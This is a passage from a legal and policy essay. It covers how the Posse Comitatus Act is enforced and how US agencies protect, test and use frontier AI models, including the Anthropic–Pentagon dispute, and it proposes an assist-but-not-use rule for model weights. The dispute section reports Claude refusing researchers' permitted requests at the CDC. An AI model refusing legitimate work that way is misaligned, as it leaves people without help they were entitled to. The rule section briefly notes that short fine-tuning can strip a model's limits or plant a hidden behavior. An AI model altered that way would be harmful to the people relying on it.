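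The summary of the Congressional Research Service's 2018 study mentions "a handful" of known prosecutions, but the body describes only two, which may be two versions of one case. In Texas in 1879, a deputy federal marshal named Walter Johnson used blank warrants, which he filled in on the spot, to arrest men he suspected of running illegal stills. State officials freed the men and arrested Johnson. He then got soldiers of the 10th Cavalry to help him arrest the suspects again, along with the officials who had freed them.

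A grand jury indicted two Army officers, Captain Nolan and Lieutenant Henry Flipper, for providing the soldiers. Flipper was the first Black graduate of West Point. In December 1881 a jury acquitted Nolan, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Flipper. Flipper gave a different account in his memoir. He wrote that he and Nolan held suspected ammunition thieves overnight for the same marshal, that Nolan pleaded guilty for both of them, and that each paid a one-dollar fine. The Congressional Research Service found no reports from the time that support this account.

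The Act has produced no confirmed convictions in almost 150 years. Even after Judge Breyer found in 2025 that the government had willfully violated it in Los Angeles, no charges appear to have followed.

The main reason is that the Act depends on the Justice Department to prosecute people who were probably carrying out the president's wishes. The president can dismiss an attorney general who brings such a case and pardon anyone convicted. The department may also have approved the operation in advance, as its Office of Legal Counsel did with arrests outside the border zones.

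A later administration could bring charges, since federal prosecutors generally have five years to do so. But the president who gave the order probably could not be prosecuted, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity for official acts. The officers who obeyed could say they believed the order was legal. In the government's appeal brief in the Los Angeles case, Shumate and colleagues argue that a violation is willful only if the person knows the conduct is unlawful. If they are right, a favorable legal memo protects almost everyone who relies on it, and the department that writes the memo also decides whether to prosecute.

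### Excluding evidence

A criminal defendant can invoke the Act without the Justice Department's cooperation. Judges sometimes exclude evidence from unconstitutional police searches so that the police have less to gain from searching illegally. Defendants have asked for the same remedy when soldiers gathered the evidence, although the Act does not mention excluding evidence.

The first important case was *United States v. Walden* (1974). The Treasury Department used three Marines as undercover agents to catch store employees illegally selling guns to minors and to people from other states. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals found that this broke Navy regulations, but it allowed the evidence because the violation seemed neither deliberate nor likely to recur. It warned that it might decide differently if violations became widespread or repeated.

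Other federal courts adopted that condition, which defendants can rarely meet. Many judges do not decide whether the military broke the rules, because they would admit the evidence either way. Later defendants therefore have fewer established violations to cite as proof of a pattern.

State courts have occasionally been stricter. The Congressional Research Service lists cases from Oklahoma, Colorado and Hawaii in which courts excluded evidence from military undercover agents who had targeted civilian drug dealers with no proven connection to a base or its personnel. A higher court later reversed the Colorado decision on other grounds.

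Defendants have also tried to use the Act to end their cases. This helped defendants at Wounded Knee because their charges required proof that officers acted lawfully, but few other charges do. Courts have refused to dismiss charges even against people whom the military captured abroad.

### *United States v. Dreyer*

In late 2010 Steve Logan, a civilian agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service in Georgia, began looking for people sharing child pornography online. He and two colleagues used RoundUp, a police program that recognizes known illegal files by their digital fingerprints. In 2011 he used it to search the file-sharing network Gnutella for computers anywhere in Washington State that were offering such files. RoundUp could limit a search by location but could not single out members of the military.

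Logan downloaded two images and a video from one computer and requested a subpoena for its owner's name. On the form he wrote that the large military presence in the area made a military suspect likely. The owner was Michael Dreyer, a civilian who had once served in the Air Force. Logan sent his findings to Navy investigators in Washington State, who gave them to the local police. The police relied mainly on his report to get a search warrant. A later search of Dreyer's computer found 21 videos and more than 1,300 images, and a federal court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

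Dreyer appealed, and three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that Logan had broken the rules against military policing. Their opinion, available on Justia as *United States v. Dreyer* (2014), examines Logan's claim about the area. RoundUp could place a computer only to within 25 or 30 miles, and a circle of that size included much of the state's civilian population. In Federal Way, the city RoundUp had named, about 0.4 percent of adults served in the armed forces, the same share as nationwide.

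Two of the three judges also excluded the evidence. They saw the pattern that earlier courts had not found, because Logan routinely searched this way and had worked on at least twenty other similar investigations. The government also insisted that the military could monitor every computer in any state with a base.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who was in the majority, added that the Act's criminal penalty did not then cover the Navy, so courts had little besides excluding evidence to deter it. He thought the Army and Air Force were less likely to do anything similar because their personnel would risk prison. Given the record of prosecutions, he probably overestimated that risk.

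In November 2015, in *United States v. Michael Dreyer*, a larger panel of eleven Ninth Circuit judges restored the evidence. Eight of them agreed that Logan had clearly violated the restrictions, but they blamed confusion within the institution, not deliberate defiance, and thought the military should have a chance to correct itself. Government lawyers had assured them that it was already changing its practices. The judges also noted that in 2013 the Defense Department had issued its first new regulations in about twenty years.

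The judges' own opinion includes reasons to doubt that confidence. Logan had testified in another case that his agency's headquarters cleared the operation in 2010. He also said that his superiors had placed no restrictions on him after the first panel found his conduct illegal. In 2018 the department removed the regulations the judges had cited, leaving the detailed limits in its internal instruction.

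Judge Marsha Berzon had written the opinion excluding the evidence, but she joined the eight who restored it. She accepted the Navy's assurance because no case of this kind had come up before, and she wrote that exclusion would be the right remedy if something similar happened again. The other three judges would exclude evidence for a violation of the Act only if Congress told them to. They pointed out that Congress had provided for exclusion in its laws on wiretapping and foreign intelligence surveillance, but not in the Act.

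Two of those three also denied that Logan had done anything wrong. They compared him to a Navy patrol that looks for misbehaving sailors in a bar, sees a civilian commit a crime and calls the police. The comparison would be fair if Logan had searched somewhere sailors were likely to be, but he searched a whole state and testified that he was not looking only for military computers.

The result had some deterrent effect, but a weak one. A Navy agent who repeats Logan's search can no longer claim that the law is unclear, and the next defendant can quote Berzon's warning. But an agency that devises a new method can reasonably expect leniency the first time, and it may do better in court if its agents never understood the rules, an excuse the Ninth Circuit said it would not normally accept for violating the Constitution.

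The judges had good reason to hesitate to exclude the evidence. Exclusion could have freed a man with more than a thousand illegal images, while the Navy would have lost only a civilian prosecution it did not need to win. Exclusion also does nothing about soldiers who close a road or stand guard at a raid, since they can do so without collecting evidence.

### Damages

The Act does not give individuals a right to sue, as the Second and Seventh Circuits have held. Someone injured by soldiers can seek compensation only under another law.

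One possibility is to sue the responsible officials for violating the Constitution, as residents of Wounded Knee did in *Bissonette v. Haig*. The Eighth Circuit let their claim go forward, and its decision stood in 1988 because the Supreme Court did not have enough justices to review the case. But the Court has since become reluctant to allow constitutional damages suits in new situations.

An injured person can also sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes it pay for some injuries its employees cause. The government is liable only when its employees act within the scope of their authority, and soldiers who violate the Posse Comitatus Act are acting outside it. Proving that the soldiers broke the law can therefore give the government a defense.

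Suing the local police who worked with the soldiers is also difficult. In *Panagacos v. Towery* (2017), police officers had used military investigators to infiltrate a group of protesters. The Ninth Circuit gave the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials unless the law at the time clearly showed that their conduct was illegal. The Congressional Research Service observes that the lack of precedent for holding police liable seems to lead to immunity, and each grant of immunity does little to create that precedent. Its account of civil suits includes no one who has collected damages for a violation.

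### Injunctions, and why California could sue

An injunction can stop an ongoing deployment. To get one, plaintiffs must show that the conduct is illegal, that the law lets them bring the claim, and that they have standing, meaning that the conduct is harming them or is likely to soon.

Individuals have trouble establishing standing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who objected to the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, because they had not shown that it had harmed them or was about to. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), it held that a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds without showing that police were likely to choke him again. The woman with the megaphone whom troops turned away at a roadblock in Carpinteria would have had the same problem, because she would have struggled to show that it was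 likely to happen to her again.

California had a stronger claim because it could challenge the deployment as a whole. President Trump had taken over its National Guard, and federal troops were doing work that normally belonged to civilian police. In September 2025, Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found a continuing risk that the government would act illegally and injure the state. At the time, 300 Guard members were still in Los Angeles, and Trump had talked about sending troops to Oakland and San Francisco.

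California also needed a legal basis for its suit. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), the state claimed that the defendants had acted ultra vires, or beyond their legal powers; that they had violated the Tenth Amendment; and that the Defense Department and its secretary had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. California enforced the ban through the ultra vires claim. In this kind of claim, a plaintiff can ask a judge to stop officials from exceeding their authority even if Congress has not created a right to sue.

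In June 2025 Judge Breyer declined to issue an order based on the Posse Comitatus Act because California had not shown that a violation had occurred or was likely. He ruled for the state after a three-day trial, where it could use the military's emails and training slides and question its officers under oath. Few individuals could afford to build such a case, even if a court agreed to hear it.

Shumate and colleagues object that nobody may use a criminal statute to obtain a civil injunction against the government, and that California lacked standing. Their best argument is that an ultra vires claim succeeds only against blatantly lawless conduct. Breyer himself conceded that earlier cases did not give clear answers, and an official who chooses the wrong side of a real legal dispute is not being blatantly lawless. California can reply that an order to do four things on the task force's own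 list of forbidden activities was more than an honest mistake.

If the government wins on all these points, outsiders will have almost no way to enforce the ban before troops complete their mission. Congress may have intended this, since it wrote only a criminal penalty into the Act. But that would be strange, because the Act's sponsor feared that a president would substitute his will for the law.

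Breyer's injunction is on hold and the appeal is pending. Whether a state sues also depends on politics, because a governor who welcomes the troops has no reason to do so.

### Self-restraint

These remedies rarely work, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that soldiers still don't police civilians often, and that the Act has its greatest effect through the military's voluntary compliance. Soldiers learn the rules in training, and military lawyers review requests for help. The Army has tended to read the ban broadly when it believes that the Act applies.

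The best evidence is that the Navy adopted similar limits for itself and the Marines when the Act did not yet cover them. These limits were in place by the time of the *Walden* case, years before Congress required such rules in 1981. But in that case, three Marines had worked undercover despite the regulations. Much of the other evidence comes from internal directives and articles by military lawyers, which show what the forces told their members to do more reliably than what the members did.

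Some of this restraint would probably have happened without the Act. Commanders have their own reasons to avoid police work, which takes soldiers away from training and can turn the public against them. In 1973, military advisers opposed sending troops to Wounded Knee even though President Nixon could have invoked the Insurrection Act. Their reluctance was useful, but it does not show that the ban was working.

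Cases where the military might otherwise have helped are more informative. In 1977 Hanafi Muslim gunmen took hostages in Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department asked the military for grenades in case the gunmen began killing people. The military was slow to respond, and one legal writer attributed the delay to caution after the Wounded Knee rulings. If so, the law changed the military's behavior, though perhaps too much, since other judges had approved help such as delivering equipment. The help for the Waco raid is a better example, because Army lawyers blocked only the part that went too far.

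Self-restraint cannot do much when the people responsible for it misunderstand the rule. The Waco lawyers examined a particular request and understood the limits that applied to it. Logan's superiors had similar rules to follow, but they approved his whole search operation based on what the Ninth Circuit called an entirely incorrect understanding of the restrictions.

In Los Angeles, the officers did understand it. Their lawyers briefed every soldier and Marine on the rules for using force, and the task force's commander testified that compliance with those rules was his second priority, after the troops' welfare and safety. The troops also learned to report violations, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no known reports. The lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance, because the Defense Department had told the troops that some of the forbidden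 activities were legal.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders does not help much in such a case. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks a court-martial. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit an obvious crime. But a private ordered to hold a perimeter around a drug raid cannot easily know that the order is illegal when judges use three different tests and the department's lawyers have approved it. The duty is more realistic for generals and their legal advisers, who can question a plan before anyone carries it out.

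Generals also have to obey the civilians who lead the department. The Congressional Research Service traces the military's restraint to its long acceptance of civilian authority, and for most of the Act's history that tradition gave officers a good reason to stay out of policing. In Los Angeles, it gave them a reason to go further into policing, because their civilian leaders instructed them to.

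## What US agencies do to protect AI models, and how they use them

US agencies help companies protect their AI models mainly under two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026. Both also encourage the agencies to use those companies' models. Neither separates protecting models from using them the way the Posse Comitatus Act separates military support for the police from policing by the military.

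### An order on testing and a memorandum on theft

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

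Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as expanding national security oversight without introducing licensing.

The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and several other matters, including "use". Officials and developers could therefore agree that agencies will run a model only to test it, which would come close to an assist-but-not-use rule. But the order does not require such an agreement and sets no penalty for breaking one. It also does not define "access". Testers can learn a good deal by sending questions to a model on the developer's computers, but if they hold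 the weights, they can do almost anything with the model that the developer can.

The order is mostly about protecting hospitals, banks and government networks from hackers who use AI. The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addresses protecting the models themselves from theft. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" through the AI Security Center, an NSA office that deals with industry.

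The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, hardening data centers and doing security research that companies cannot do alone. Government and company specialists may also carry out test attacks together. The memorandum mentions distillation attacks, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of the model it wants to imitate.

This part of the memorandum does not limit what officials may do with the access they gain while helping. A classified annex, due in early September, could contain such a limit, but the public could not check whether it does.

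Other parts of NSPM-11 push agencies toward using the models. Agencies must make the most advanced ones "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They must also set up exchanges for sharing models with one another, so a model that one agency obtains for its missions may soon reach several others. They must ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

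That last requirement is sensible, since no army wants a supplier that can switch off its equipment during a battle. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that security agencies depend on technology they did not design and cannot replicate. But without the ability to switch off its model, a company cannot stop an agency from misusing it.

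NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. This suggests that a developer that falls out with the government over how agencies use its model could also lose some help against spies, unless an official grants an exception.

The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls this lip service. That is harsh, but the provision adds little because it mainly requires agencies to follow laws that already apply to them.

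### What changed in the fall

The deadlines for both the testing framework and the security partnerships had passed by December 2026. Neither document requires agencies to publish their agreements with companies, so outsiders may not learn the terms.

In late September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord does not limit what agencies do with the companies' models.

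On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* explains that the name follows his September order that agencies use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and other failures, and suggest better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

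Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Clayton oversees agencies that want to use frontier models, and Michael negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. The two civilian agencies have other interests, but none of the leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which until now has done much of the government's model testing.

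### Protecting, testing and using

Advising a developer on how to prevent theft of its model is protection, measuring how well the model can hack is testing, and having it search intercepted messages is use. An official with a copy of the model's weights could quickly do all three.

The NSA does all three as an institution. It reportedly uses Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed this to two unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

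The AI Security Center also has a part in both protecting and using AI models. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from a group that places technical experts in government, reports that the center helps with evaluations and advises a project on running commercial models on the most highly classified systems. The project belongs to the NSA and US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace. The same general leads both organizations. Small Wars Journal, which covers military affairs, describes an existing arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which specialists with security clearances evaluate and harden commercial models for national security work.

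The table shows how the roles overlap across the government. It combines the assignments in the two June documents with Horizon's guide and court records.

| Agency | Protects developers' models | Tests models | Uses models for its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes, through the AI Security Center | Yes, and decides which are "covered" | Yes, reportedly including Mythos Preview |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Yes, as a partner in the same program | Yes, before deploying them | Yes |
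| Director of National Intelligence and other intelligence agencies | Yes, as a partner in the same program | Help set test methods | Yes |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Yes, as a partner in the same program | Have evaluated models before | Yes, for science and national security |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Works with AI companies on cyber defense | Helps develop the classified tests | Helps others obtain models for cyber defense |
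| Treasury Department | No assigned role | Helps develop the classified tests | Used Claude until March 2026 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | No assigned role | Yes, under voluntary agreements | No assigned role |

Some of this overlap makes sense. People who break into foreign networks know how foreign spies will try to break into American ones, and few of them work outside the NSA. An agency that plans to run a model also has to test it first. But every agency with a formal part in the security partnerships also wants to use the models for its own missions. The armed forces are reluctant to do police work, but these agencies have no similar reluctance to use the models.

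### Whether a civilian agency should do the testing

The executive order gave the NSA a job that many in the industry expected a civilian agency to keep. CAISI already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers and had also evaluated foreign models. Under the order, its parent institute is only one of several bodies the lead agencies consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the NSA's role in the classified tests "a significant institutional choice". Horizon reports that OpenAI and others argued publicly that a civilian agency should be responsible for evaluation.

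A month before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), co-written by former Trump White House AI adviser Dean Ball, described how a civilian version could work. Developers would voluntarily give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI found that the model put important systems at risk, it would tell CISA. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and businesses prepare.

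Ball and Frazier argue for this plan mainly because it needs no new law. They also think developers would agree to it, since a company that skipped the tests would take the blame for any later attack. They say CISA must handle information about the models as carefully as it handles reports of software flaws, or companies will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

The best argument for the NSA is its competence. Judging whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes people who have broken into one, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. The civilian plan depends on CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director when Horizon wrote its guide.

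The argument against having the NSA test models is that it has other uses for what it learns. If a model under test finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, a civilian tester has good reason to tell the software's maker, but the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign targets. Because the NSA also hacks, thirty days of early access to a powerful hacking model could be very useful to it, regardless of what it promised about testing.

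That concern is persuasive, but whether the tester has another job that the model would help with matters more than whether it is civilian. The Energy Department is civilian, for example, but uses frontier models in its own research. CAISI comes closest to having no such job. The NSA could write the classified parts of a test and let CAISI run them, with the model staying on the developer's computers. The NSA would then receive the results it needs without getting early use of the model. This arrangement would be slower, and CAISI would need more staff with security clearances.

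### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest evidence of how the government regards limits on its use of AI is its dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side contests.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security work. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

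In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

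The Pentagon's position was that a supplier should not decide what the military may do within the law. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael, the negotiator, later described a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception. If his account is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander should not have to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

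Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. It refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he formally designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems.

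Michael warned in his memorandum supporting the label that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. The government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's conduct also fit poorly with the claim. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

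On August 27, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute behind the label, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

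Hegseth had also used a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which challenges go to the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals. On September 25 that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that it does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malicious intent too.

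The two courts can both be right about the statutes, which are worded differently, but their findings on motive conflict. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the company's public statements and the exclusion, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Lin has the stronger argument. Hegseth denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael listed its statements to the press in his memorandum among the reasons its risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit has a fair point about the product, since a model trained to refuse requests can keep refusing them after its developer loses access to it. But the refusals at that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government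 to fix the problem. Refusals like these are a reason to test a model before buying it, and perhaps to buy a different one, but they are a weak reason to treat the developer as a danger.

The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Lin's injunction against the first label and the related measures remained in force, but the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts under the second statute (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed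 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither side in the case disputes the facts that matter most for an assist-but-not-use rule. Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract. The company could not see what Pentagon staff asked Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The Pentagon could have broken the limits without Anthropic finding out, though nothing in the case suggests that it did.

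Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, has observed that contracts increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). A government can reasonably object to a private company writing limits on national defense, and the public has little protection if those limits disappear whenever a less scrupulous supplier offers to sell without them. A sheriff cannot waive the Posse Comitatus Act to get more help from the Army, because Congress set the limit. Congress could likewise decide whether agencies may use AI for mass surveillance, instead of leaving that decision to Hegseth and Amodei.

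### What existing law bars

Suppose the NSA receives a copy of a model while helping a developer secure it, then runs the model to translate intercepted foreign messages. The Posse Comitatus Act would not forbid this, because translating messages for intelligence analysts is not law enforcement.

Most of the agencies in the table also fall outside the Act. The CIA, CISA and the Energy and Treasury Departments are not armed forces. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and employs both soldiers and civilians, but in the Office of Legal Counsel's view the Act does not cover the civilians.

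The Act and the rules based on it could still apply to some uses of AI. The Navy investigator in *United States v. Dreyer* would presumably have broken the restrictions just as clearly if he had used a frontier model for his search. The violation was searching for civilian suspects, so it would not have mattered how the Navy got the model. The armed forces could arguably lend a model to the police under § 272, which covers "any equipment", as long as the police ran it themselves and no other law or contract prevented the loan.

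Congress drew a similar line for the CIA in the National Security Act of 1947, which created the agency. Its director has "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Members of Congress feared that an organization with both secret intelligence and police powers could become a secret police. The CIA restriction is firmer than the Posse Comitatus Act in that it covers the agency's functions as well as its formal powers and has no exception for other laws or emergencies, but it carries no criminal penalty.

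The CIA still found a way around it. From 1967 to 1974, its Operation CHAOS collected information on Americans in antiwar and other protest movements, on the grounds that foreign governments might be influencing them. In 1975 the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford had appointed to investigate the agency, reported that the program had built an index of about 300,000 names of people and organizations. The commission accepted that looking for foreign influence was a proper task but found that parts of the program had unlawfully exceeded the CIA's authority. An agency that helps a developer guard against foreign spies would also start with a proper task, and could go beyond it in the same way.

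The existing bar on internal security functions would probably apply if the CIA used a frontier model to monitor American protesters, but not if the agency used the model to study a foreign army, even if it had kept the model without the developer's permission.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, sets general rules for the intelligence agencies. Section 2.6 governs the help they give to law enforcement and other civil authorities, and it does four things:

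- It lets them cooperate with the police to protect their own employees, information, property and facilities.
- It lets them take part in law enforcement to investigate or prevent spying by foreign powers, international terrorism or international drug trafficking, unless other law forbids it.
- It lets them provide special equipment, technical knowledge or experts to any federal department or agency, and to local police when lives are in danger. The providing agency's general counsel must approve each loan of experts.
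- It lets them give any other help that the law does not forbid.

Section 2.6 would let the NSA help the FBI catch a foreign spy who was stealing model weights. It is less useful as a limit. Its last item permits almost any help that other laws do not prohibit, and the section covers only help to public authorities, so it does not govern what an agency may do while helping a private company. A president can also amend or revoke the order without asking Congress.

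The requirement that a general counsel approve each loan of experts is the part most worth copying, because a named official must review each case before work starts. But that official works for the agency that wants to help, so the check is weaker than an outside one.

Other parts of Executive Order 12333 restrict how agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans. Those rules would apply to an analyst who used a model to search Americans' messages, but they do not address whether the agency should have had the model.

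Laws against theft would not clearly stop an agency from copying a model either. The main federal computer crime statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" protective or intelligence activity by a U.S. intelligence agency. The federal trade secret theft law similarly exempts otherwise lawful government activity. An official who copied weights to sell them could still go to prison, but one who copied them under orders for an intelligence purpose would have a much better defense. A third statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. It would cover leaking a model to a rival company, but it does not mention running the model inside the agency.

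A developer could seek compensation if the government copied its model weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe money for using or disclosing them after guaranteeing confidentiality. But it also held that courts should not block a lawful taking for public use when the owner can sue for payment afterward. So a developer might win payment but be unable to make the government delete the weights.

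## An assist-but-not-use rule for AI weights

Existing law does not clearly stop an agency from running a model it obtained while protecting it, so a firm ban would probably have to come from Congress. Nobody appears to have proposed basing such a ban on the Posse Comitatus Act, so the rule below and its comparison with military law are the author's own.

The closest published idea concerns government use of AI in general. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress name sensitive tasks, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence work, and forbid agencies to use AI for them unless a statute approves the particular system. The president would submit a plan describing the system, its users and its safeguards, which Congress would negotiate and vote on. O'Keefe cites the Posse Comitatus Act as a familiar law with the same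 basic structure.

O'Keefe's ban would apply only to certain tasks, however the agency got the system, while an assist-but-not-use rule would apply to any task if the agency got access by helping to secure the system. The rule would stop the NSA from translating foreign messages with a model it had kept after helping to secure it. O'Keefe's ban might not, because his list of candidate tasks does not include foreign intelligence.

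### The parts of the rule

The core of the rule is that anyone who gains access to a developer's unpublished weights while giving security assistance may not run, copy, alter or direct the model, or hold the keys to it. The cases below cover two exceptions, for unavoidable copies and for capability tests.

| Part | Military law | Rule for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Five armed services; government lawyers disagree about civilian staff | Anyone who gets access through the assistance, and anyone they pass a copy to |
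| Permitted help | Information, equipment, training, maintenance | Threat intelligence, test attacks, staff vetting, hardened data centers |
| Barred acts | Searches, seizures, arrests and similar acts | Running, copying, altering or directing the model, or holding its keys |
| Effect of a good purpose | A mainly military purpose takes an act outside the ban | A security purpose permits the listed help but does not excuse a barred act |

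Because the rule applies based on a person's access to the weights rather than their employer, it would cover an NSA analyst, a contractor and a Commerce Department engineer in the same way. It also has to cover people who receive a copy later. Otherwise, an NSA team could give the weights to another agency that had never helped the developer and so had no duties toward it.

The rule should also cover agencies that access weights uninvited. Otherwise, an agency that broke in secretly would be freer to use a model than one the developer had asked for help. The rule should not cover weights that a developer has published. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government can run OpenAI's published gpt-oss models on isolated classified networks without having a relationship with the company or negotiating a usage policy. Anyone else can download those models too, so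 a special ban on agencies would protect nothing.

The rule should list the permitted kinds of help, as Congress did in 1981, so that lawyers need not argue over what "use" means. By default, a helper who can do the job without a working copy of the model should not get one. Most advice on locks, passwords, hiring and network design doesn't require a copy.

The barred acts need closer definitions, because each has a version that an official could honestly think harmless.

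- Running means having the model produce any output at all. It includes asking the developer's own staff to put the agency's questions to the model.
- Copying means making another set of the weights, whole or partial. It should include distillation, because a model trained on another's answers can gain much of its ability without anyone opening the file.
- Altering means changing the weights, usually by further training. A short period of training can strip out a developer's limits or add a hidden behavior, so the developer should make even security repairs itself, on the agency's advice.
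- Directing means deciding what the model does without touching the weights, for instance by dictating its standing instructions or choosing which requests it refuses.
- Holding the keys means having the passwords or decryption codes that would let someone do any of the other four.

The ban on altering is less severe than it may look, because even a paying customer does not automatically get to change a model, and an agency that is only protecting the model has a weaker claim to do so. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Defense Department needs its contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify the AI systems it buys.

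Directing is the hardest of the five to define because there is no clear line between it and advice, which the judges in the Wounded Knee cases disagreed about. An agency might tell a developer that an account belongs to a foreign spy and that the model should stop answering it. This should count as advice as long as the developer can refuse without being penalized in other dealings. That condition is hard to meet, because the agency may also be one of the developer's largest customers.

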